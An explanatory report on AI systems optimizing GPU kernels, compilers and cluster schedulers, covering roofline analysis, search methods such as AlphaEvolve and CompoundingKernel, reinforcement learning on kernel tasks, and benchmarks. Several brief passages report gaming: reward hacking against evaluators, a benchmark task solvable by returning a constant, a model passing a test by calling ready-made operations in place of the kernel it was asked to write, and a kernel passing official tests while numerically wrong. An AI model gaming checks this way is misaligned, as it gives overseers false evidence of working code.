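# AI systems optimizing their own software infrastructure: kernels, compilers and cluster scheduling

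## The software between an AI model and its chips

A layer of low-level software turns a large AI model, written as a series of mathematical operations, into work for chips. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does much of the world's AI computing) or a similar chip. Compilers translate the code people write into instructions a chip can execute, and optimize those instructions for speed. Serving engines run trained models for users. Cluster schedulers assign jobs to machines in a data center and set when each job runs. AI systems now write and tune some of this software, including code used to train and serve those same systems.

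### From a line of PyTorch to the GPU

PyTorch is an open-source Python library for building and training neural networks. In PyTorch, `a @ b` multiplies two matrices. Suppose each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, with entries in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number. The result has about 16.8 million entries, each a sum of 4,096 products.

By default PyTorch passes this job to a library of ready-made kernels. On NVIDIA's chips the library is cuBLAS, which uses a rule of thumb to pick the kernel variant likely to run fastest at that matrix size, according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. A programmer who wants more speed can call `torch.compile`. According to PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023), TorchDynamo then records the model's operations as a graph, and the compiler TorchInductor generates fast code from it. TorchInductor's main building block on GPUs is Triton,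 an open-source, Python-like language for writing kernels.

TorchInductor chooses a kernel for a matrix multiplication by timing candidates on the chip, a method called autotuning. PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor's CuteDSL backend* describes the steps (a GEMM is a general matrix multiplication). The compiler first rules out any source of kernels that cannot handle the matrices' size or number format. It then fills in templates to produce candidate kernels, times them, keeps the fastest and stores the choice for next time. One newer source, which NVIDIA maintains, can offer hundreds of candidates for a single multiplication, so the compiler estimates their speed with a formula and by default times only the best five. Autotuning is much older than today's language models. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) already relied on it for kernels on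 ordinary processors.

The winning kernel then runs on the GPU. The H100, a data-center GPU that NVIDIA (2022) introduced, has 132 multiprocessors that work in parallel. Together they contain 528 tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add small blocks of matrices. The chip also has 80 GB of main memory and a faster 50 MB cache.

To use all this hardware at once, the kernel cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads on one multiprocessor. The group works through the two input matrices slice by slice, loading numbers, multiplying them and adding the products to running totals. With tiles of 256 by 128 entries, the example needs 512 tiles. If each multiprocessor takes one tile at a time, the H100 finishes 396 tiles in three full rounds and the other 116 in a fourth, which leaves 16 multiprocessors idle.

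A small change in a matrix's size can make it fit a chip badly. NVIDIA's guide gives an example for the older A100, which has 108 multiprocessors. An output matrix 1,536 columns wide divides into 108 tiles, one for each multiprocessor. Adding eight columns makes 117 tiles, and the nine left over need a second round, which roughly doubles the running time. Much of kernel engineering is avoiding such losses, and the right choices depend on the matrix and the chip.

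### Serving engines and schedulers

A chatbot runs a long series of such operations to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang organizes that work. It groups requests from many users into batches and manages the memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token.

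The cluster scheduler works at a higher level, on whole jobs and machines. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, queues jobs and allots them computing resources. According to NVIDIA, it runs on more than half of the top ten and more than half of the top hundred supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking. Google has its own scheduler, Borg.

Different groups maintain these pieces. PyTorch, its compiler and vLLM are open-source projects under the PyTorch Foundation. Triton has its own maintainers, who review and accept changes and stay responsible for them. Under Triton's *Governance Structure*, some maintainers handle single modules, others oversee the whole project, and a lead decides when they cannot agree. NVIDIA maintains cuBLAS, and its kernels are mostly not open source, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Where is bmm source code?*, so outsiders can write competing kernels but cannot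 fix NVIDIA's. NVIDIA also maintains Slurm, having bought its main developer, SchedMD, but Slurm remains open source.

### How fast an operation could be

An engineer who makes a kernel twice as fast may have written a superb kernel or replaced a terrible one. To tell which, it helps to know the shortest time the chip could possibly need. Williams and colleagues supplied a simple way to estimate this, the roofline model. They wrote it in terms of speed; in terms of time it reads:

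time = max(operations / peak arithmetic speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between a chip's main memory and its processing units. An operation's running time can be estimated as the time its arithmetic takes or the time its data takes to move at that rate, whichever is longer. The estimate doesn't add the two times because a GPU can fetch data for some threads while it calculates for others. An operation is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if moving the data does.

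The H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Its tensor cores can do about 990 trillion BF16 operations a second on ordinary matrices, according to a footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024). The 1,979 trillion listed in the datasheet assumes matrices with a special pattern of zeros.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a benchmark for AI-written kernels, calculates the work needed to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Each of the 16.8 million outputs takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. The kernel must also read two matrices and write one, which moves about 100.7 million bytes (96 binary megabytes).

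Adding the same two matrices moves just as much data but needs only one operation per output. Tensor cores cannot be used for this, so the addition runs on the GPU's ordinary cores, which can do about 120 trillion BF16 operations a second according to NVIDIA's early specifications.

| | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 16.8 million |
| Bytes moved | 100.7 million | 100.7 million |
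| Time for arithmetic | 0.138 ms | under 0.001 ms |
| Time for moving data | 0.030 ms | 0.030 ms |
| Roofline | 0.138 ms | 0.030 ms |
| Limit | compute-bound | memory-bound |

The multiplication involves 8,192 times as many operations as the addition, yet its roofline time is less than five times as long. Faster arithmetic would not speed up the addition, because it is memory-bound. Memory-bound operations get faster by moving fewer bytes, usually through fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel. Suppose a separate kernel then replaces every negative sum with zero. It has to read the whole result from memory and write it back. Together, the two kernels read or write a full matrix five times, at about 0.010 ms each. A fused kernel does so three times, which reduces the minimum time from 0.050 ms to 0.030 ms.

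The number of users sharing a chip can also affect which limit applies. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* considers one neural network layer on an older GPU, the V100. With 512 inputs in a batch, the layer performs 315 operations for each byte it moves and is compute-bound. With a single input, it performs one operation per byte and is memory-bound, because the chip must fetch all the layer's weights but does little arithmetic with them. This is a major reason serving engines batch requests.

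The fraction of roofline is the roofline time divided by the measured time. A kernel that took 0.2 ms for the example multiplication would score 0.69. Scores below 1 are normal, since the formula leaves out the delay of starting a kernel and optimistically assumes that each input crosses from main memory only once. If each of the 512 tiles fetched its own inputs from main memory, the traffic would reach 1.6 billion bytes and take 0.48 ms, making the multiplication memory-bound. A good kernel reduces this traffic by arranging its tiles so that they can share data through the cache. A score above 1 means that something is wrong with the measurement or the kernel, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab treats even a score of exactly 1 as a reason to look closer.

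### From a faster kernel to a faster system

A kernel is only one part of a running model, so its speedup shrinks on the way to the user. Amdahl's law gives the amount. If a part takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

A hypothetical model takes 100 ms to complete a task and spends 20 ms of that in one kernel. Making the kernel twice as fast would save 10 ms, so the task would take 90 ms and the system would be about 1.11 times as fast. Reducing the kernel's time to zero would make the system only 1.25 times as fast.

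In practice, the speedup of a whole system can be much smaller than that of a single kernel. When PyTorch's engineers added the NVIDIA-maintained kernels to TorchInductor, the best BF16 kernel ran 1.73 times as fast as the best existing alternative. In tests of three whole language models running in vLLM, the largest BF16 gain was a 6.5% cut in response time. The large kernel gains had appeared only at certain matrix shapes, with no improvement at others, and the models also spend time on work other than matrix multiplication. A few percent is still worth having for a company that spends heavily on chips and electricity. Estimating how much faster a whole system became requires knowing the share of its running time spent in the kernel, as well as the kernel's speedup.

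### Optimizing and maintaining

Kernels suit automation because a program can test their most important properties, correctness and speed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* describes a test that runs a new kernel and a trusted one on the same random inputs, then compares their outputs and running times. The outputs need only agree within a small tolerance, since adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. With this test, an AI system can try hundreds of versions without a person reviewing any of them.

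Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, extend the argument to schedulers and other systems software. They point out that researchers can easily check whether a program for spreading work across machines has placed every task. The code that must change is often short enough for a person to read and understand. Researchers can also test candidates in a simulator instead of a live data center. Each of the team's AI-driven searches took a few hours and cost at most several tens of dollars.

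The argument is strongest for a single kernel and gets weaker as the system grows. Even a kernel that gives the right outputs on a sample of inputs may be wrong on others. The follow-up paper *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) acknowledges that for something as complex as an operating system or a database, it is hard to build a simulator that is accurate and takes little compute to run. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) says that testing an AI-written data system across workloads, thread counts and failures can take hours for one round and weeks for a whole project.

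Besides optimizing this software, maintainers have to find faults, support new chips, review other people's changes and take responsibility for the result, often for years. PyTorch's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* reports that the project took in 4,415 commits (recorded code changes) in the second quarter of 2026. Simpson's *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (2026) reports that in the next quarter PyTorch shipped three releases and added its first support for NVIDIA's new Rubin chips. Contributors also closed more than 3,000 issues (reports of faults and requests for changes) in one month, many of them from an old backlog. At vLLM, developers removed an outdated execution engine and 37,000 lines of code with it. That leaves the project with less code to test and repair, a benefit that speed benchmarks don't measure.

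New chips keep creating more of this work. NVIDIA's H100 introduced hardware for moving large blocks of data in the background and new ways for multiprocessors to share memory, and a kernel needs precise control over features like these to get near the chip's peak speed. Other companies supply chips too, and in October 2026 PyTorch (2026) listed new or expanded support for those from Google, Amazon, IBM and AMD. Google and Meta are building the version for Google's chips together. Moving a program to Google's chips can be as simple as changing the device name, but reaching full speed can require reworking the program.

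Projects consider maintenance as well as speed when deciding whether to accept new code. PyTorch's engineers require any new source of kernels for TorchInductor to improve performance, and they also ask whether it will add to their own team's maintenance work or whether its supplier has committed to maintaining it long term. Review takes time too. Contributors to Triton are told not to expect prompt reviews, because maintainers may put their own work first. If an AI system produces a hundred fast kernels in an afternoon, someone has to review them all and keep the accepted ones working on the next chip.

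AI's effect on this software can be judged by how much faster AI makes it and how much of its upkeep AI can take over. Measuring the speedup requires timing the new code against a good baseline (the existing code it has to beat), preferably on a whole system. The share of upkeep is harder to measure because so much of the work is deciding which changes to accept and dealing with whatever breaks afterwards.

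## How AI systems search for faster code

AI systems usually find faster code by trial and error. A language model proposes a change, a program called the evaluator checks and times the new code, and the outcome informs the next proposal. The systems differ mainly in how they use these outcomes. Some store them for later attempts, and others use them to train the model.

### The basic loop

In its simplest form, the search works like this:

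```
best = starting code
notes = empty
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = model's proposal, given best and notes
    if candidate does not compile:
        add the code and the error message to notes
    else if any test output is wrong:
        add the code and the mismatch to notes
    else:
        time candidate over many runs
        add the code and its time to notes
        if candidate is faster than best:
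            best = candidate
return best
```

*KernelArc* (2026) defines the goal as finding the kernel with the best speed score among those that pass every correctness test. The evaluator also has to stay fixed. In the workflow that *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes, the AI may edit only the kernel, not the tests, data or reference code, so any gain has to come from the kernel.

Take the earlier example of adding two matrices and replacing every negative sum with zero, where fusing the two kernels lowers the minimum time from 0.050 ms to 0.030 ms. A search might go as follows (the measured times are invented):

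| Attempt | Change | Result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Two separate kernels | Correct, 0.056 ms | Yes |
| 1 | Merge them into one | Does not compile, because a variable has no type | No |
| 2 | Declare the variable | Wrong output: the code compares the first input with zero, not the sum | No |
| 3 | Compare the sum with zero | Correct, 0.037 ms | Yes |
| 4 | Have each thread load eight neighboring numbers at once | Correct, 0.032 ms | Yes |
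| 5 | Double the number of threads per group | Correct, 0.034 ms | No |

Attempt 4 reaches 0.94 of the roofline, so little is left to gain. The search rarely goes this smoothly for harder kernels. The loop always builds on the fastest kernel so far, so it can get stuck when every small change makes that kernel slower, even if a completely different design would be faster.

### AlphaEvolve

One approach is evolutionary search, which keeps many programs, uses a model to alter the promising ones and retains the variants that score well. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version.

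To use AlphaEvolve, an engineer first supplies starting code and an evaluation function, which takes a program and returns one or more scores. Special comment lines mark the beginning and end of each block that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The rest of the code stays fixed and connects those blocks to the evaluation function. The starting code must be complete, but it can be as crude as one-line functions that return constants. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, however, calls for starting code that already works correctly and only needs to perform better.

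Each round then has five steps:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with some other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. A prompt sampler puts together the prompt. It contains the programs, their scores, instructions for proposing changes and any background the engineer has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a piece of the old code and its replacement. It can also rewrite a short program in full.
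4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, and the evaluators run the resulting child program.
5. The child goes into the database with its scores and may become a parent in a later round.

Many of these rounds run at the same time. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was faster and produced most of the proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produced better ones. To keep the proposals varied, the prompt sampler can choose at random between different wordings. It can also use instructions that a model has suggested, which evolve in a separate database.

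Evaluators can test candidates in stages, starting with small, easy cases and running more demanding tests only on programs that do well. Engineers can also reduce what needs testing by limiting what the system can change. The AlphaEvolve team let the system change only the rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, so it could not break the arithmetic. They collected input shapes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of the shapes, and used the other half to test whether the rule worked on shapes it had not been tuned for.

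Selection has to balance improving the best programs against keeping a variety of others. AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older ideas to do this. MAP-Elites sorts programs by their characteristics and keeps the best of each type, so a slow program with an unusual design can survive. Island models evolve several populations separately, which stops one early success from taking over all of them. Scoring programs on several measures also helped, often even when the engineers cared about only one. The team guesses that programs that do well on different measures have different structures, which gives the models more varied examples.

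To test whether evolution helped, the team ran a version that gave the models the same initial program every time. This version did clearly worse on both test problems, which were finding faster matrix multiplication algorithms and packing spheres. Using only a small model also worsened results on the multiplication problem. Both problems are mathematical, so the size of these effects may differ for kernels.

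Several open-source frameworks use related methods. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among those that followed AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve, by Asankhaya Sharma, keeps AlphaEvolve's general design. ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) is designed to need fewer attempts and adapts its choice of language model during the search. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) began as a method for improving prompts. A model reads a record of each run and describes what went wrong before proposing a revision. GEPA keeps candidates that do best on at least one test case, even if their average score is lower.

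### Agents that read a profiler

A running time shows that a kernel is slow but not why. A multiplication kernel might be fetching the same numbers from main memory repeatedly, or its tensor cores might sit idle waiting for data. These faults need different fixes, so engineers tell them apart with a profiler, which records what the chip does while the kernel runs.

AI agents, models that work in steps with tools, can use profilers too. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, a planner agent uses the best kernel so far, its profile and the history of earlier runs to propose directions to several coding agents, each in an isolated GPU environment. *Argus* (2026) tested how much the detail of such measurements matters by giving five existing agent workflows 25 trials each on the same Triton kernel. The model, budget and correctness checks stayed the same while the measurements varied. All five workflows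 found faster kernels when the agents could request measurements for particular regions of the code.

Alibaba's Atrex-Kernel-Agent combines a profiler with a library of expert knowledge. According to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, it begins by calculating the operation's roofline and writing a plain but correct kernel. It then repeats a cycle:

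1. Profile the kernel and identify what is holding it back.
2. Look up relevant techniques in the knowledge base.
3. Write a plan that names the bottleneck, the sources consulted and the expected effect.
4. Make one kind of change, for example to the tiling or the memory layout.
5. Test the result for correctness and then speed, and normally undo the change if the kernel got slower.

Making one kind of change at a time slows the search, but it shows which edit caused a gain. The knowledge base holds 298 reference-kernel files and 244 documents on optimization methods, programming tools, known pitfalls and chip specifications. The agent must take every hardware figure from this knowledge base and cite the source. If the agent uses an unsourced peak speed or bandwidth, the run is invalid.

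A long record of failures can also mislead an agent, because an idea that failed on an early version of the kernel may work on a later one. To address this, the team uses "optimization dropout": when the agent sees nothing left to try, the system hides part of the record of earlier attempts and hands the work to a fresh agent. The system keeps the accepted kernel, along with the full log for auditing the run.

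The team tested Atrex-Kernel-Agent on three operations, with one input shape for each, on an accelerator they call XPU-A. One operation was attention, which language models use to relate tokens to one another. The kernels had to be written in FlyDSL, a language almost absent from the models' training data. The table compares a model given one standard prompt with the same model working inside the agent. The production kernel is the hand-tuned one already in use.

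| Attention kernel | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of roofline, standard prompt | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Fraction of roofline, with the agent | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Speed relative to production kernel, standard prompt | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Speed relative to production kernel, with the agent | 1.11 | 1.17 |

With the standard prompt, Qwen passed the test by using PyTorch's ready-made operations instead of writing a FlyDSL kernel. The kernel it wrote with the agent was 6.7 times as fast as the PyTorch version, but only 11% faster than the production kernel. The production kernel was easier to beat than usual because the attention heads were an awkward size for the chip, which limited it to 0.36 of the roofline.

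These results come from single timed runs and compare one pass with a long search, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the knowledge base, the profiler, optimization dropout or simply more attempts. The knowledge base clearly helped with another of the three operations, for which it contained a FlyDSL reference kernel. Qwen adapted and tuned that kernel, which cut the time from about 2.8 ms to 0.079 ms, compared with about 0.095 ms for the production kernel.

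### CompoundingKernel and the measurement limit

In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search at Amazon, with more than a thousand Claude Opus 5.5 agents working at once. The agents wrote a kernel for NVIDIA's B200 chip for each of the 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA's public benchmark. Each search began with a PyTorch definition of the operation and no example kernel, but the agents could consult the web and NVIDIA's code libraries.

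Every problem has an archive, a database of all the correct kernels so far, with their run times and the parent kernel each one came from. Agents can query the archive, but only the evaluator can add to it. A controller, also a Claude agent, reads the archive and either picks a parent or calls for a new design. It writes a separate direction for each "child" agent. A child makes one change, debugs it and normally stops as soon as it has a correct kernel. Because the agents keep no memory of their own, the team could stop them all, repair the surrounding software and resume from the archives.

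The controller may choose a parent that is slower than the current best. On one problem, a layer of a language model, the search had reached 9.71 times the baseline's speed when the controller called for a rewrite of the attention code to use the B200's newer tensor-core instructions. The first version of the rewrite reached only 1.52 times the baseline, and the basic loop would have discarded it. The next version addressed a shortage of registers, the chip's fastest storage, and reached 7.10. A third combined the new attention code with the best kernel so far and reached 13.97, and its descendants reached 27.36. That was about 10% faster than the best kernel not descended from the rewrite, which reached 24.87.

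By November 11, 2026, the kernels ranked first on three public leaderboards. Across the 209 problems on those boards, they ran a geometric mean of 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's optimized PyTorch baseline (median 3.78). Two kernels were slower than the baseline.

The team also tested whether a language model makes a good controller. They compared it with a coded tree search, which ranked the kernels in the archive by a formula:

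score = speed / best speed + 0.7 × √(ln(kernels in archive + 1) / (children + 1))

The formula's first term favors fast kernels, and its second favors kernels with few children so far. Both searches used Claude for the child agents and had 24 hours per problem. The controller's search found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. At an equal number of attempts, the controller did better on only 15 problems and worse on 23. The controller was therefore no better than the formula at picking what to try, and it won by keeping more agents busy. The formula-based search left capacity idle because it waited for a whole batch of children to finish before starting the next. A formula with better scheduling might have closed much of the gap.

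Measurement was also a bottleneck in the main run. Reliable timing takes 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs on an otherwise idle GPU. Early on, agents had reserved every GPU, with about five more calls waiting for each, but the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Agents kept a GPU reserved while their code compiled on a CPU and while a command shell started, which took 12 to 15 seconds. The team moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other fixes at the same time. The number of candidates measured per hour then rose 3.6-fold with the same GPUs and number of agent slots.

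Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits such a search more than the number of agents does. This fits both results, but the team has not tested it directly by varying the number of agents. The gains from extra measurements also shrink. The first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total gain, although small later improvements decided many leaderboard positions.

Amazon's experience with reference material differs from Alibaba's. In Amazon's comparison on 233 problems, requiring agents to consult technical documents made no measurable difference to the final speeds. When consulting the documents was optional, agents soon almost stopped doing so. Technical faults put the group with required reading at a disadvantage, so the documents could still have a small benefit. The programming language may explain part of the difference between the two companies' results.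 Most of Amazon's kernels are in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's long-established language, whereas Alibaba's test used a language that the models had hardly seen.

### Training a model on kernel tasks

Unlike the searches described so far, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes kernels, the evaluator scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write kernels that score well. The designers have to decide what to reward and find enough tasks for the model to train on.

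Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave an early demonstration. They trained the open model QwQ-32B on 180 tasks from KernelBench, the Stanford lab's benchmark. An incorrect kernel scored zero, and a correct one scored

0.3 + baseline time / kernel time

so a correct kernel twice as fast as the baseline scored 2.3. The model had several turns at each task and saw the test results after each one. A poor first kernel can lead to a good third one, so each turn also earned credit for later scores, multiplied by 0.4 for every turn in between. Suppose the first kernel fails, the second is correct but runs at half the baseline's speed, and the third runs at twice its speed. The scores are 0, 0.8 and 2.3. The first turn's reward is 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4² × 2.3, or about 0.69, even though its kernel failed.

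The team tested Kevin on 100 tasks outside its training set, with 16 parallel tries of eight turns each. The share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. The average speed of the best kernel rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of PyTorch's ordinary mode, which runs operations one by one without `torch.compile`. When Kevin wrote the same number of kernels per task as separate first attempts, without feedback, the average speed was only 0.65 times PyTorch's.

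Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, scaled this up at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They needed far more tasks than existing benchmarks offered, so they collected operations from two widely used Python libraries and had a language model combine up to five PyTorch operations into one task. They kept 6,000 tasks after removing those that involved randomness, ran too quickly or too slowly, or closely resembled tasks in KernelBench, which they reserved for testing.

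They also replaced Kevin's kind of reward. Some tasks allow huge speedups and others almost none, so rewarding raw speed favors easy tasks and freak results. CUDA Agent's reward has four levels:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 |
| Correct, but without a clear gain over PyTorch's ordinary mode | 1 |
| Takes over 5% less time than the ordinary mode | 2 |
| Takes over 5% less time than both the ordinary mode and `torch.compile` | 3 |

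On KernelBench's 250 tasks, training raised the share of Seed1.6's kernels that were correct and faster than `torch.compile` from 27.2% to 96.8%. The average speed of its correct kernels rose from 0.69 to 2.11 times that of `torch.compile`. Training with raw speedup as the reward instead produced a model that beat `torch.compile` on only 60.4% of tasks.

The first training run collapsed after 17 steps, which the team traced to how little CUDA code was in the original model's training data. They fixed this by first training the model on simpler, single-attempt tasks and on examples of its own successful work.

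CUDA Agent also beat Claude Opus 4.5, which was faster than `torch.compile` on 66.4% of tasks in the same setup. Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Qu and colleagues report that the top public leaderboard results on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) come from searches with fixed models. The two approaches can be combined, since a trained model can propose the code in any of these searches.

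### Requirements, costs and limits

| Method | Needs | Main cost | Cannot search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Starting code and a scoring program | Thousands of model replies, plus as much as 100 compute-hours to test one candidate | Changes outside the marked blocks |
| Atrex-Kernel-Agent | A profiler and an expert knowledge base | A profile and a test in every cycle, and upkeep of the knowledge base | Savings elsewhere in the system, since it works on one kernel at a time |
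| CompoundingKernel | An archive and many GPUs for testing | Over a thousand agents, with a full build and timed run for every candidate | Gains on chips other than the one it measures |
| CUDA Agent | Thousands of varied tasks and a model the team can train | Training a model with 230 billion parameters, with 128 GPUs for testing alone | Qualities that its four reward levels leave out |

A team that searches with a model it does not train can switch to a better one as soon as it comes out, but must run a new search for every kernel. Reinforcement learning takes more compute at the start, but the same training serves every kernel the model later writes. It does not remove the need to search. CUDA Agent, which was trained this way, still takes up to 200 turns on a task.

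All four methods can improve only what the evaluator measures. Novikov and colleagues rule out tasks that need manual experiments, and Baronio and colleagues warn that their speedups hold only for the input sizes and the GPU they tested. Gaps in the tests can also lead a search to bad code, including programs that earn a high score by exploiting the evaluator, which is known as reward hacking.

Fixing errors that the official tests miss need not make the final kernel slower. One early CompoundingKernel candidate ran at 5.73 times the baseline's speed and passed all the official tests, but the team's extra checks found that its rounding errors grew too large on some other input shapes. The repaired kernel ran at only 4.17 times the baseline's speed, but the search continued from it and reached 15.20 times.

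Readable code is harder to search for than fast code, because no simple test measures readability. AlphaEvolve lets engineers use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity. CompoundingKernel optimized for speed, and its final kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines. Qu and colleagues say agents write such code faster than a person could audit it.

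## How fast and how correct AI-written kernels are in tests

Published tests of AI-written kernels give very different results. In one, the best model's kernels run faster than human experts' kernels, while in another they reach only about a tenth of the speed the hardware allows. The researchers measured the kernels against different standards and gave the models very different amounts of time and help.

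### KernelBench

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab released KernelBench in February 2025. In each of its 250 tasks, a model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a faster one with the same outputs. Level 1 has 100 single operations. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a fused kernel could speed up, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks, such as the image-recognition network AlexNet.

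The lab's measure is called fast_p:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as the baseline) / (all tasks)

Suppose a model attempts four tasks. One kernel is wrong, so it counts as a failure however fast it is. The others run at 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5 times the baseline's speed. Then fast_0 is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%.

The lab first gave each model one attempt per task on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. The table shows fast_1 for four of the models, measured against PyTorch's ordinary mode.

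| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |

DeepSeek R1 did best, but its kernels beat PyTorch on only 49 of the 250 tasks, just under 20%. Most failures were broken or incorrect kernels. R1 and o1, which reason at length before answering, wrote such kernels for up to 55% of the tasks, and the other models did so for more than 70%.

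More attempts helped on some tasks. DeepSeek V3's fast_1 on Level 2 rose from 4% to 37% when it had 100 attempts at each task, but it never wrote a correct kernel for 34 of the Level 1 tasks, all variants of convolution. When models could revise their kernels after seeing error messages and profiles, the best scores rose to 43% on Level 1, 72% on Level 2 and 18% on Level 3.

*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, describes a more thorough test of what the same models could do. METR built an agent that ran eight attempts at a time and based new attempts on earlier kernels, favoring fast ones. It made up to 300 attempts per task (40 with o1, which cost more) and could consult documentation for Triton and CUDA. The runs cost up to $35, compared with about $1 in the original test.

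For each task, METR took the fastest kernel that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 had written, and counted a speedup of 1 if none of them beat the PyTorch code. The original results averaged a speedup of 1.05, and METR's agent reached 1.81. OpenAI's newer o3-mini also reached 1.81 by itself. METR attributes the improvement mainly to the agent design and better prompts. The extra attempts also helped, since speeds were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts. Optimizing a task with o3-mini paid for itself once the program had run for an average of 27 hours on an H100.

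### Why beating PyTorch is a weak standard

The PyTorch programs in KernelBench are plain, untuned code, and each task uses fixed input sizes on one GPU. When METR asked its agent to adapt FlashAttention 2, a leading expert-written attention kernel, to new constraints, the agent failed. METR did not conclude that its agent could replace kernel engineers.

Some tasks were also flawed, and METR removed 45 of the 250. One kind asked for the average of a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. That average depends only on the length of the list, so a program can return a constant without computing the softmax. Other tasks ran so briefly that fixed delays, such as starting the kernel, could hide the difference between good and mediocre code. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later enlarged these tasks, which lengthened one simple operation (replacing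 negative numbers with zero) from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms.

Even on a sound task, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch does not reliably indicate how much faster it could still get. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, found almost no correlation between the two in a set of AI-written kernels (0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel could run ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the roofline minimum.

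The team, from NVIDIA, therefore scores kernels by how close they come to the roofline. Its 235 problems come from 124 AI models. They include 46 from the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust a model's weights, and 33 that use 8-bit or 4-bit number formats. A correct kernel's score is:

score = (baseline time − roofline time) / ((kernel time − roofline time) + (baseline time − roofline time))

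Suppose the roofline is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the roofline scores 1. Incorrect kernels score 0.

An NVIDIA AI agent also wrote the baselines by optimizing the original programs, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. The team kept the fastest valid version of each. Lin and colleagues report a median score of 0.732 for the agent's work, equivalent to closing about 63% of the gap to the roofline. These optimized programs are now the baselines, so a new kernel that only matches one of them scores 0.5.

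The CompoundingKernel kernels that topped the benchmark's leaderboards in November 2026 averaged 4.40 times the speed of these baselines. Unless some of those kernels beat the roofline, the baselines ran at no more than 0.23 of it on average. An AI-optimized PyTorch program can apparently still be made much faster.

### Atrex-Bench: the kernels a company runs most

SOL-ExecBench gives each problem equal weight, but a company's chips spend far more time on some operations than on others. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues, the Alibaba team behind Atrex-Kernel-Agent, published Atrex-Bench, which accounts for this. They recorded live services on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. From 1,303 profiles of about 20 deployed models, they took 30 operators (operations such as attention) and 440 shapes (input sizes).

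Each operator's weight is its share of the recorded GPU time. Attention alone has a weight of 0.361, and the top five operators make up about 64% of the total. The score has three steps:

1. Shape score = roofline time / measured time, for each shape with correct outputs.
2. Operator score = the median of its shape scores, or 0 if no shape is correct.
3. Total score = the sum of weight × operator score over all operators.

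This example uses three operators and invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and normalization rescales a list of numbers.

| Operator | Weight | Shape scores | Operator score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.7 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.028 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 0.2 | All incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| Normalization | 0.1 | 0.50, 0.60, one incorrect | 0.55 | 0.055 |
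| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.083 |

An unweighted average would be 0.20, because the good normalization kernel would count as much as the slow attention kernel. The formula also doesn't penalize the incorrect normalization shape, so a model can get a good operator score while failing on most shapes. Readers therefore need to see the share of correct shapes alongside the score.

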